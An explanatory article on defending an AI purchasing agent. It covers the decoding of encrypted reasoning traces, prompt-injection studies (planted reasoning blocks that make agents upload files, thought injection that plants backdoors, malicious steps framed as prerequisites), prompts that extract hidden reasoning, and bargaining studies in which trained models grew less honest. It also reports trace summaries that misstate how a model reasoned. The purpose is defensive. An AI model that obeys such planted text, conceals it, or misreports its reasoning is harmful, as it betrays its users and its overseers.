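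OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, described a separate operation, dating back to the first week of July, to extract reasoning traces from the company's models. OpenAI said the operators had manipulated the models into reproducing their reasoning and had not broken its encryption. It linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for that link.

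In a separate experiment, Panfilov and colleagues gave Kimi K3 the first 1% of a decoded trace from Claude Opus 4.8 and let it finish the reasoning and the answer. On 29 of 30 questions, its answer shared more phrases with Claude's than it did without the fragment. A comparison model, Inkling, showed no such effect. The result would make sense if Kimi K3 had learned from Claude's traces, but the researchers say their small test can't establish that.

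### What was in the published logs

Developers often publish records of their agents' work so that others can reproduce it. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, and decoded 315,320 reasoning blocks from them. They then used a language model to search the decoded text for private information, which appeared in 0.3% of the blocks and 4.9% of the sessions (328). The items from real users' sessions included 62 API keys (codes that give software access to a paid service), 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

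The researchers recovered 704 items from real users' sessions, and only 64 were completely absent from the readable conversation. The other 640 appeared there at least in part, so a thief could have found many of them without decoding anything. This overlap is also a sign that the decoding worked, since the weaker model presumably hadn't seen those conversations.

The 64 hidden items are more worrying, because the people who published them could not have known they were there. Some may have come from the model's memory of earlier sessions. Others may have stayed in the block after the user deleted them from the visible text. Asking an agent to remove secrets from a log could make things worse, because the model tended to list them in its trace first.

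Suppose the buying firm replaces every visible "9.50" in a session with "[removed]" and posts the session on a support forum. The block would still contain the ceiling, and before the fixes, seller B could have had it decoded. The firm can't edit the block, so it should delete all such blocks before sharing a log. It should also change any password or key that its agent handled in a session it has already shared.

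### Hidden instructions and misleading summaries

A block can also bring information into a conversation. Some agent tasks take so long that people continue a session someone else has published instead of starting again. Panfilov and colleagues planted an instruction in a block and put the block into a session with GPT-5.6 Sol. The user asked only for a script to add a closing slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 took over a long research task and uploaded a file of notes after every change.

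This is prompt injection with text that neither the user nor a monitor reading only the visible conversation can see. The model is also likely to trust the instruction, because it takes the block for its own earlier reasoning. If the firm started from a purchasing session that a consultant had prepared, a block in that session could have told the agent to send every rival's quote to the consultant's favourite seller.

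The researchers also used the decoded traces to check the summaries that providers show to customers. On one competition maths problem, the summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning described a methodical calculation of lengths and angles. It left out the start of the decoded trace, where the model recognised the problem and stated the correct answer, 60, before calculating anything.

Panfilov and colleagues report a "considerable number" of misleading summaries, but don't say how common they were. Some decoded traces, especially from OpenAI's models, were in clipped, half-grammatical language that wouldn't show in a fluent summary. So for the firm, a sensible summary is weak evidence of sensible reasoning.

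### Remedies and their costs

The providers acknowledged the report, and by August the attacks no longer worked. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the main change was to tie each block to the conversation and the model that produced it. The table compares this change with the other remedies they discuss.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The provider stores the trace and gives the customer only a random reference number | Anyone decoding or planting a block, since the customer doesn't have one | Storage, a more complicated service, and a conflict with customers who want no data retained |
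| The provider ties each block to an account | Strangers decoding blocks from published logs | Little, though colleagues with separate accounts can't continue each other's sessions |
| The provider ties each block to a conversation | Anyone moving a block into a new conversation | Customers can't freely edit, shorten or branch a conversation |
| Each model accepts only its own blocks | A weaker model revealing a stronger model's trace | An agent that switches to a cheaper model loses its earlier reasoning |
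| The provider cancels suspicious blocks or retires old keys | Further use of blocks that have already leaked | Cancelling needs the provider to notice the leak; retiring a key also stops honest customers from resuming old sessions |

Tying blocks to conversations is the most complicated of these. Panfilov and colleagues suggest linking each block to the one before it with a check value:

c = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(previous trace ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

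H is a hash function, ‖ joins its inputs, and the salts are extra values that make the hash harder to guess. The provider puts c in the new block's associated data. If seller B sends the block from another account or in another conversation, c differs and the provider rejects the block.

A long conversation eventually has to drop some of its older material, which is called compaction. If the provider requires an unbroken chain, removing one old trace invalidates every block after it. The researchers therefore propose checking only that the remaining blocks are still in their original order. An attacker could still replay a whole conversation from the start, but would need all of it instead of a single block.

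According to Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, researchers at Xint reported in October a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process that had let them move traces between models.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since restricted editing. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that if someone changes an earlier message, OpenAI's system now discards the reasoning that came after it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (Xu (许), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn) describes Anthropic's measures. API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 can't edit the conversation history of Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, older Claude models can't read newer models' traces, and only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting trace from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Limiting the trace to an organisation instead of one user should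 let a colleague take over the buying agent's session while keeping sellers out.

These changes don't necessarily protect logs that are already public. Panfilov and colleagues say the only remedy for old blocks is to retire the keys. They propose letting business customers prove that a session is theirs and exchange its blocks for new ones. Without such an arrangement, retiring a key could also destroy evidence. An investigator could then read the trace from last spring's purchase only if the provider had kept a copy of the old key or of the trace.

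### The model can still read the trace

A model has to decrypt its earlier reasoning to continue from it, so Panfilov and colleagues describe encrypted traces as at best "semi-hidden". Someone who can talk to the right model in the right conversation can try to persuade it to reveal its reasoning, and no check on the encrypted block will stop that.

The buying agent gives sellers this opportunity whenever it bargains by message. Encryption keeps seller B from taking the block elsewhere, but if the agent's reasoning contains its price ceiling, only the model's refusal to reveal it and any filter on the agent's messages keep the ceiling out of a reply.

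Models have become better at refusing to reveal their reasoning. In an internal OpenAI test that O’Shei reports, attacks recovered protected reasoning from earlier in the conversation 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. The lower rate would be a serious obstacle for a rival who needs thousands of traces, but it might not be for a seller who wants one number. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, a seller who made about 350 attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. The firm should therefore limit how many messages a seller can send, as well as rely on the model to refuse.

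### Getting models to reason in the open

Other researchers have obtained reasoning without decoding any blocks, by getting the model to write it where the user can see it. Lu and colleagues developed Reasoning Exposure Prompting, in which the user shows the model worked examples whose answers include the reasoning, and the model tends to follow the pattern.

The researchers tested this only on open-weight models, partly because closed providers' terms restrict such extraction. With open-weight models, they could compare the visible reasoning with the hidden trace from the same response. The similarity between the two, measured by shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.48 with the best format and 0.13 when the researchers simply asked the model to repeat its reasoning. The visible reasoning was less similar to the trace the model would normally have written, scoring 0.29. Yet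 a student model trained on the visible reasoning performed 96.7% as well as one trained on real traces.

The results of *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) look more exact. Its method gets a model to repeat reasoning it has already done, and recovered 17,645 tokens of an 18,119-token Gemini 3.5 trace. However, the researchers tuned the method using the reported length and, where available, the provider's summary, then judged the results partly by the same two measures, so a good match is less impressive. Summaries can also mislead. In one case, the method produced 33,463 tokens for a trace of 32,948, so the copy can't have been exact unless the two counts used different rules.

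*Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren et al., September 2026) used a standard feature of the providers' APIs to make closed models write out their reasoning with the usual reasoning mode off or, for GPT-6 Astra, at its lowest setting. The table shows the models' scores on 80 competition maths problems.

| Model | No reasoning | Normal hidden reasoning | Reasoning written in the open |
|---|---|---|---|
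| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.5% | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.5% | 93.8% |

The visible reasoning helped the models solve the problems. On coding problems, it brought all four models within three percentage points of their normal scores. It helped Opus less on a set of difficult questions from many fields, raising its score from 24% to 27%, while normal reasoning scored 33%. Astra's results are harder to interpret because it was still doing some hidden reasoning.

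But useful reasoning may still differ from what the model would have written in private. Luo and colleagues compared visible and private reasoning in open models and found similar wording and kinds of steps, though the visible versions were about 40% longer. They say the text from closed models may just be a by-product of making the model write in an unusual place. They reported the method to OpenAI and Anthropic.

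These doubts matter less when the secret is in the conversation. A model that knows the ceiling is 9.50 can write the correct figure even when its reasoning is completely new. A seller who only exchanges messages with the buying agent couldn't use this particular method, because it requires control of the software that calls the model.

### Who pays for the newer defences

The providers have kept adding protections. O'Shei reports that OpenAI now scans for leaked reasoning in what its models send to outside tools. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes several layers of defence, from training the model to shutting down coordinated campaigns.

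In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said early evidence suggested that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by 90% to 99%. The measure counts the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, according to *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. It probably can't count extraction that Anthropic didn't notice, so the true reduction may be smaller.

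Efforts to stop distillers also burden honest customers. Xu reports that Anthropic's filters wrongly block fewer than one in a thousand requests, but that since 24 September the company has charged for requests blocked by filters of that accuracy. Some developers also have to update their software. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away paying customers who were distillers.

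O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning, and that hiding it lets a faulty agent run for longer before anyone stops it. The newer defences make this worse for customers, because a filter that blocks a distiller's request for the trace will also block a customer's request.

Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider no longer encrypting the reasoning traces of older models, so that many more people could check how those models reason. Rivals would gain less from the traces once open models had caught up, but providers would still have to deal with dangerous information in them. The firm could then read everything its agent wrote, if it let an older model do its buying.

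## Untrusted text: what an attacker gains from knowing the agent's next step

A seller can influence the buying agent without seeing its reasoning, because the agent reads the seller's web page and the seller can write anything there. The agent's model receives a single string of text that contains the firm's instructions, the agent's earlier steps and the page it has just opened. Markers separate these parts, but the model may still follow a sentence on the page as if it were an instruction from the firm, a weakness that prompt injection exploits.

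Suppose an AI agent is buying air filters, and a dishonest seller's page asks any visiting agent to email its owner's customer list to an outside address. The request has nothing to do with the purchase, and most current models would ignore it. If the page instead says that new business customers must pay a deposit into a separate account, that looks like ordinary terms of sale, and the agent reads it just as it is deciding whom to pay. Researchers have good evidence that models are worse at resisting requests that fit the task. They know much less about how much knowing the agent's plan helps an attacker, who could guess without it that a buyer will soon pay someone.

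### Requests that fit the task

The agent can't ignore everything a page asks for. Seller B may really need a tax number, or accept orders only in multiples of 50. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to pay the latest electricity bill and has to take the amount and the account from the bill itself. If someone has added a service charge payable to another account, the agent would pay it with the same tool as the bill, so a rule that allows payments would allow both.

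Many researchers test such attacks on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and chat. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare planted requests close to the agent's correct next step with unrelated ones. A language model wrote the close requests after seeing the user's request and the correct next step. If the agent was about to schedule a regular payment of 50, a close request might ask for a different date or a payment of 51. An unrelated request might ask it to change the user's password. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, for four of the seven models.

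| Model | Unrelated request | Close but incorrect | Close and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |

The other three models showed the same pattern. But many of the incorrect outcomes, such as a payment one day late, would be worth little to an attacker. The attacker's goal also changed with the wording, and the researchers used different checks for the two kinds of request. Gong and colleagues say their results don't show that staying close to the task helps an attacker with a fixed goal.

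*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) gives two examples with the same goal. In the first, the planted text says the user's task is finished and orders the agent to use the attacker's tool. In the second, it presents that tool as a check to complete before the user's task, and the agent uses it and then continues with the task. The paper warns that the two examples don't show that this approach would work in any given case.

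Requests that fit the task are also harder to detect. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) compared emails that differed only in whether one clause claimed an authority the user hadn't given. On 8,400 such emails, two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The email alone doesn't show what the user has authorised, so no detector that reads only the email can reliably tell the two kinds of email apart. A monitor that is also given the agent's instructions has a better chance.

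### When the attacker can only guess the task

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, gave the attacker less information. The attacker had an ordinary role, such as a buyer in a dispute, and knew what sort of decisions the agent makes but not its exact task. The researchers wrote 90 cases, each with one harmful outcome and several planted texts that argued for it in different ways. In one case, the platform's records authorised a refund of $899.99, but the buyer wanted $1,074.99.

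Across five models, the attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs. Direct requests for the harmful outcome succeeded in 15.0%, false claims about the facts in 18.6%, and false claims about the rules in 21.2%. A filter that removed suspicious text cut the success rate of direct requests to 2.4%, but false claims about the facts still succeeded in 12.1% of runs. The filter often left in claims such as "the authorised refund is $1,074.99" because they look like information.

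In all 90 cases, the agent had to make the decision that the attacker wanted to influence, which a real attacker couldn't count on. If only one in five agents that read the text were about to decide on a refund, the same attack would succeed about 3% of the time. An attacker who knew what each agent was about to do could put the text only where it was relevant. This is probably the clearest advantage of knowing the plan, though Zhang, Bertran and colleagues didn't measure it.

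### Tests that vary what the attacker knows

The earliest of these tests varied only the names in the planted text. *AgentDojo* used text that addressed the model and claimed to come from the user, and tried it with correct names, wrong names and no names. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) repeated the comparison for attacks that try to leak personal data.

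| Names in the planted text | Success in *AgentDojo*, 2024 | Success in the 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |
| Correct user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Correct model | 44.8% | 14.3% |
| Both correct | 47.7% | 16.8% |

Using the correct names helped attackers a little. A wrong guess halved their success rate in the 2024 tests but made little difference in the 2025 tests, so giving an agent a false name probably wouldn't protect a firm much. The tests also used models that are now old, and an attacker can't learn what an agent will do next from a name.

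Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, let an attacker add steps to an agent's plan. They tested Agent-E, a web agent that writes a list of steps and reviews the list as it works. In attacks aimed at the user's private data, an added step unrelated to the user's task never succeeded. A step on the same subject as the task succeeded 35.6% of the time, and a chain of steps leading from the user's request to the attacker's goal succeeded 53.3% of the time.

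The type of question mattered even more. Steps that fitted the task steered the agent's answers to questions of opinion 94.7% of the time, but its answers to questions of fact only 18.7% of the time. The firm would therefore be safer asking which seller offers the lowest total price with delivery by the 28th than asking which seller is "best". These figures probably overstate what a seller could achieve just by knowing the plan, because the attacker in this study could also change it.

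Attackers can also gain from knowing how a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences by trying a text, observing the result and revising the text. These attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. One common technique was to present the malicious step as a prerequisite for the user's task. Reminding the model of the user's task doesn't stop this, because the model takes the malicious step to complete that task.

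One of the 12, MELON, runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions both times, those actions probably came from planted text. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% with full knowledge of it. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and feedback. A seller who sees the buying agent once a month would have far fewer chances to improve the planted text.

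*ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the question. Its attacker reads a harmless conversation between the user and the agent, picks a detail such as an unfinished task, and plants one message that uses the detail to justify a malicious action. On AgentDojo tasks, this attack succeeded 33.8% of the time, compared with 20.3% for the benchmark's standard attack. But ChatInject, an earlier method that imitates chat formatting and doesn't depend on reading the user's conversation, reached 32.3%.

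The wording seems to explain much of the gain. Han and colleagues compared a plain attack, by someone who hadn't seen the conversation, with three attacks that used the detail in different ways. Using it to make the request sound urgent raised success on AgentDojo by 14.9 percentage points, while the other two ways changed it by at most 1.4 points in either direction. The conversations were unrelated to the benchmark's tasks, so the attacker learned about the user's past and not about the agent's next step.

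None of these results isolates the value of knowing the plan. A proper test would give every attacker the same goal, the same place to plant text and the same number of attempts, and tell only some of them the agent's next step. Another group could receive a false next step, to show whether a wrong guess reduces the attacker's chance of success.

### Text that imitates the agent's thoughts

Knowing how a model reasons can help an attacker much more than knowing its name. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested "thought injection", in which planted text imitates the model's own reasoning trace. The model may mistake this text for its own earlier thinking, as it may with instructions hidden in encrypted blocks.

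In one experiment, an agent had to summarise a business document containing planted text meant to make it either give an outsider access to its computer or add a backdoor to some software. The researchers ran each version of the attack 50 times.

- Ordinary instructions never succeeded.
- Text in the style of the model's own reasoning, inside the markers that normally enclose it, succeeded against MiniMax-M2.5 in 42% of runs for the computer access and 50% for the backdoor. Against GLM-5.2, it succeeded in 16% and 0%.
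- Without the markers, the same text succeeded against MiniMax in only 8% and 10% of runs.

Neither goal was related to summarising a document, so a planted request doesn't have to fit the task if it sounds enough like the agent. MiniMax's final answer also didn't mention the planted text in about 70% of the runs with the markers, whereas it almost always reported the ordinary instructions.

The comparison puts ordinary instructions at some disadvantage, because they described the attack as a hacking exercise and may have been easy to recognise. Illendula and colleagues also produced the imitation by asking the target model to carry out the attack and copying its reasoning. The imitation therefore contained the model's own plan for the attack as well as its style, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two.

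### Where a filter has to look

In the other experiment, the attacker was a user chatting with an assistant that held 150 fictional customer records and had been told not to reveal them. Of 6,000 attempts, 629 made the assistant write out at least one protected value. The value appeared only in the answer in 426 of these cases (67.7%), only in the reasoning trace in 131 (20.8%), and in both in 72 (11.4%). A filter that checked only answers would therefore have missed 131 leaks, and one that checked only traces would have missed 426.

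Removing the reasoning markers from incoming text reduced the number of leaks in two of the three models, but a larger share of the remaining leaks in those two models appeared only in the trace.

A filter therefore needs to check everything the model writes, including the text it enters into search boxes and order forms, but what it blocks should depend on who can read the text. The 9.50 ceiling does no harm in the trace if only overseers can read it. The filter should block the ceiling in anything that goes to a seller, and stop the trace from going to one. Overseers need to see more than the agent's final report. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that a successful attack can leave no sign in the agent's final response, and that this depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task afterwards.

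### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

A plan can also protect the agent. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a method called plan-then-execute. The buying agent would use it like this:

1. The model sees the firm's request and nothing from outside.
2. It writes the full list of steps: read three sellers' price pages, pick the cheapest that can deliver in time, swap the money and pay that seller.
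3. Ordinary software locks the list. As *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) suggests, it can first check the list against the firm's rules.
4. The agent carries out the steps. The pages can supply details such as prices, but the software refuses any action that isn't on the list.

A request for the customer list now fails even if the model treats it as a genuine instruction, because the plan has no step for sending email and an attacker who knows every step still can't add one. The firm can show this plan to an overseer before the agent has read anything an attacker might have written.

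A simpler version in *AgentDojo* fixed which tools the agent could use, but not the order of the steps, and reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to 7.5%. It worked well when the user's task only involved reading and the attack involved sending something. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. An attacker could also plant an instruction to wait for a later task with more useful tools, so the firm should clear the agent's memory of web pages between purchases.

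Some tasks can't be planned this way because the next step depends on what the agent reads. If seller B requires a form the firm didn't expect, the agent has to stop and ask for a new plan.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other colleagues introduced in 2025, turns the plan into a computer program and also controls the data inside each step. It uses two models:

1. A privileged model sees the firm's request and writes the program. It never sees the sellers' pages.
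2. A quarantined model reads the pages and extracts details such as the price. It can't use any tools.
3. The program stores each detail under a name, such as "price_B", and passes it between steps without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The software that runs the program keeps track of where each detail came from. Before an important action, it checks whether a detail from that source may be used there. The firm could require, for example, that the account for a payment come from its own supplier records.

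Zhang, Bertran and colleagues tested CaMeL and other defences on their 90 cases. The table gives averages for five models.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed when there is no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Repeat the user's request after each page (Sandwich) | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Remove suspicious text (DRIFT's filter) | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Also check actions against a plan (full DRIFT) | 7.0% | 88.9% |
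| Limit tools with rules written by a model (Progent) | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| Check the evidence for each action (ARGUS) | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also stopped the agent from completing most of its tasks. The researchers wrote strict rules that required amounts and recipients to come from trusted sources, but many tasks depended on details the agent discovered along the way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little usefulness under designs of this kind, because its steps rarely depend on what it reads. The buying agent's loss would depend on how much the firm could fill in beforehand. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also notes that the programs use a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

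Checking actions against a plan or a list of rules did little to stop these attacks, because they used actions the task needed anyway. In the runs the researchers examined closely, full DRIFT and Progent blocked fewer than one in ten of the tampered actions. ARGUS also did worse than in its developers' own tests, where it cut the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8% and completed 87.5% of tasks.

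The two defences with the least overhead look best in the table, but the attackers in those tests didn't adapt to them. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to Sandwich and raised the success rate from as low as 1% to over 95%. A locked plan should hold up better against adaptive attacks, since it doesn't rely on a model to recognise them.

### When the attack is inside an approved step

Even a fixed plan has blanks that untrusted text, such as a seller's page, fills in. In an example from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), the agent has to summarise an invoice for $500, and planted text makes it report $50, even though it takes only actions the user wanted. Checking the format of the values doesn't help much. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) includes 78 tests in which the attacker replaces the correct value with another of the same type, such as a link to a malicious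 copy of a program instead of the real one.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues suggest asking whether the source has the authority to decide the matter. Seller B can decide its own price, minimum order and delivery date. It can't decide what seller C charges, which account the firm has on file or how much the firm may spend. The firm can enforce these limits in three ways:

- A separate quarantined model reads each seller's page and fills in a fixed form, and ordinary software compares the forms. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for product reviews. Text on B's page can then affect only B's entry.
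- The payment account comes from the firm's records. If a page gives a different account, a person at the firm calls the seller on a number the firm already has.
- The software refuses to pay more than 19,000 dollars, whatever the forms contain.

Seller B can still lie about matters within its authority, for example by quoting 8.80 and then invoicing 9.40. That is ordinary dishonesty, and the firm can catch it by comparing the invoice with the quote before paying.

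### What outsiders may read

The evidence supports having the agent show outsiders only what they need for the current step, and having the firm set its defences as if outsiders knew the whole plan.

| Where outsiders can read it | What may appear | What to keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and order forms | The product, the quantity and, once the firm orders, the delivery address | The agent's next step, the firm's approval process, any reasoning |
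| Search boxes and requests to websites | The words needed to find the product | The firm's instructions, the name of the model |
| Public forums, shared documents and code sites | Finished work that the firm has chosen to publish | Lists of steps still to come, reasoning traces, encrypted blocks |

The firm loses almost nothing by keeping the next step out of a message, so the lack of a study isolating how much that knowledge helps an attacker isn't a reason to reveal it. Illendula and colleagues also advise organisations to limit what they disclose about which models they use, since an attacker needs to know the model to imitate its reasoning.

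But secrecy can't be the main defence, because the attackers in the Amazon study didn't know the exact task and still succeeded about one time in six. Before the firm lets the agent spend money, it should give a tester the complete plan, the model's name and a web page to edit. If the tester can get the agent to pay the wrong account, the firm needs a stricter rule for payments, however well it hides the plan.

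## Negotiation: what to tell the other side, the principal and a mediator

A seller who plants nothing on its web page can still try to learn the buying agent's plan by asking. "What's your budget?" is an ordinary question between trading partners, and the agent has to answer it. Economists have worked out how a truthful answer affects each side. In 2026, researchers tested whether language models bargain as the theory predicts and found that they often don't. One result seems to suggest that the firm should tell sellers its limit.

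### Two limits and the gap between them

The firm's reservation price, the most it would pay, is $9.50 per filter. Suppose seller B would accept no less than $8.10. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off and determines how they split the $1.40 difference, which comes to $2,800 on 2,000 filters.

A reservation price depends on the alternatives. If seller C has firmly offered the same filters at 8.80, the firm has no reason to pay B more than 8.80, whatever its budget. Telling B about C's offer brings B's price down if B was going to ask for more. But B also learns that it doesn't need to go much below 8.80.

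The usual benchmark for a fair split comes from the mathematician John Nash. If v is the buyer's limit and c the seller's, Nash's solution is the price p that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

(v − p) × (p − c).

The two gains always add up to v − c, so their product is largest when they are equal. The price is therefore the midpoint, (v + c) / 2, or 8.80 for the filters. But each side has a reason to misstate its limit. If the firm claims that its limit is 8.90 and B believes it, the price drops to 8.50.

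### What a truthful answer costs the buyer

Suppose the firm also wants a used fan unit. The seller's cost is 400 dollars, and the seller thinks the firm's value for the unit is equally likely to be anywhere between 400 and 1,200. The seller makes one final offer. At a price p, the firm accepts with probability (1,200 − p) / 800, so the seller expects to make

(p − 400) × (1,200 − p) / 800.

This is largest at a price of 800, where the seller expects 200. Half of the possible trades then fail, although the buyer always values the unit at more than it cost the seller. The table compares this with two cases in which the seller knows more.

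| What the seller knows | Price asked | Trades that happen | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the range | 800 | Half | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Whether the value is above or below 800 | 800 or 600 | Three quarters | 250 | 125 | 375 |
| The exact value | The buyer's value | All | 400 | 0 | 400 |

Exact disclosure raises the total gain from trade but leaves the buyer with none of it. The less precise disclosure helps both sides. Buyers who value the unit above 800 still pay 800, and some of the others can now buy at 600. The seller has to be able to check the disclosure, since a buyer with a value of 1,100 would also like to pay 600.

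### Why better rules don't solve the problem

In this example, every trade would go through if the buyer made the final offer. The buyer knows the seller's cost, so the buyer would offer 400 and keep the whole gain. This doesn't work when neither side knows the other's limit.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that, in general, no set of rules can make every worthwhile trade happen if both sides are free to walk away, each does best by reporting honestly what the trade is worth to it, and no outsider puts in money. Each side would otherwise gain by shading its report, and the payments needed to prevent this would total more than the trade is worth.

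The losses in the theorem need not be large. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee 2007) studies trade at a price set in advance, which each side can only accept or refuse. If the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, at most half of the possible gains are lost.

The theorem also assumes that the outcome of the deal doesn't change what a dollar is worth to either party. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops that assumption and finds cases where fully efficient trade is possible. This probably doesn't help the firm, because an order for filters won't change what a dollar is worth to it.

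### Models that gained when the other side knew their limit

Theory predicts that a negotiator who knows both sides' limits can take most of the gains. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, May 2026) found the opposite in all five models tested.

The researchers had two copies of a model bargain over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap, and varied which side knew the other's limit. In each of up to six rounds, both copies sent a price and a message at the same time. Once the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The table shows each side's average share of the available gains, counting failed deals as zero.

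| Model | Buyer, both limits secret | Buyer, seller knows the buyer's limit | Seller, both limits secret | Seller, buyer knows the seller's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 70% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 69% | 46% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 59% | 56% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 58% | 60% | 64% |

In every row, a side did better when the other side knew its limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed side set an ambitious price and the informed side gave way to it. The informed side did try to mislead. A judge model scored the informed agents between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helping the other side even at one's own expense). In a test where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller overstated its lowest price by about a dollar. But such claims didn't get informed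 agents better prices.

The test was easier than many real negotiations because a deal was always possible. Rice sellers had limits between 1.20 and 2.10 dollars, and rice buyers between 2.10 and 3.00, so a fixed price of 2.10 would have suited every pair. The experimenters also told the informed agents the other side's limit. A seller might react differently if the buyer announced a ceiling during the conversation, because the seller would have to decide whether to believe it.

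### When exact information prevents deals

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten newer models in auctions, exchanges of goods and bargaining over a single price. In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without seeing the other prices. In the exchanges, two agents swapped quantities of two goods that they valued differently. The table shows what share of the maximum gain the agents achieved when they knew only how others ranked, or how others ranked the goods, and when they knew everyone's exact values.

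| Setting and model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Exchange, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Exchange, GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Exchange, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

Disclosing exact values instead of rankings reduced the gains in the auctions for nine of the ten models. The prices still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and those pairs could have achieved more than 99% of the possible gains. But sellers asked for larger markups over their costs, and most models' buyers offered less relative to their values, so fewer pairs could agree. The drop from 94.6% to 64.1% is measured against disclosing rankings, not against disclosing nothing.

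Exact information helped more when the agents had more to work out. When they had ten goods to exchange instead of two, it improved the result for nine of the ten models and made almost no difference for GPT-6 Sol.

The filter purchase has few terms, so the agent has little reason to share exact values. If the firm and the seller also had to settle payment terms, packaging and a service contract, the agent could say that the firm prefers longer payment terms to free delivery without revealing what either is worth.

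### Will the uninformed side keep winning?

The May result depends on informed agents using their information badly, and training can change that. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward equal to its share of the gains. A trained buyer that knew the seller's limit moved the price in its own favour by about 45% of the gap between the two sides' limits. One trained seller pushed the average price above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money.

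Honesty scores fell by 0.35 points for the trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for the trained sellers, although the reward didn't encourage lying. A single model trained to play both sides favoured the seller rather than splitting the difference, and it closed fewer deals than before.

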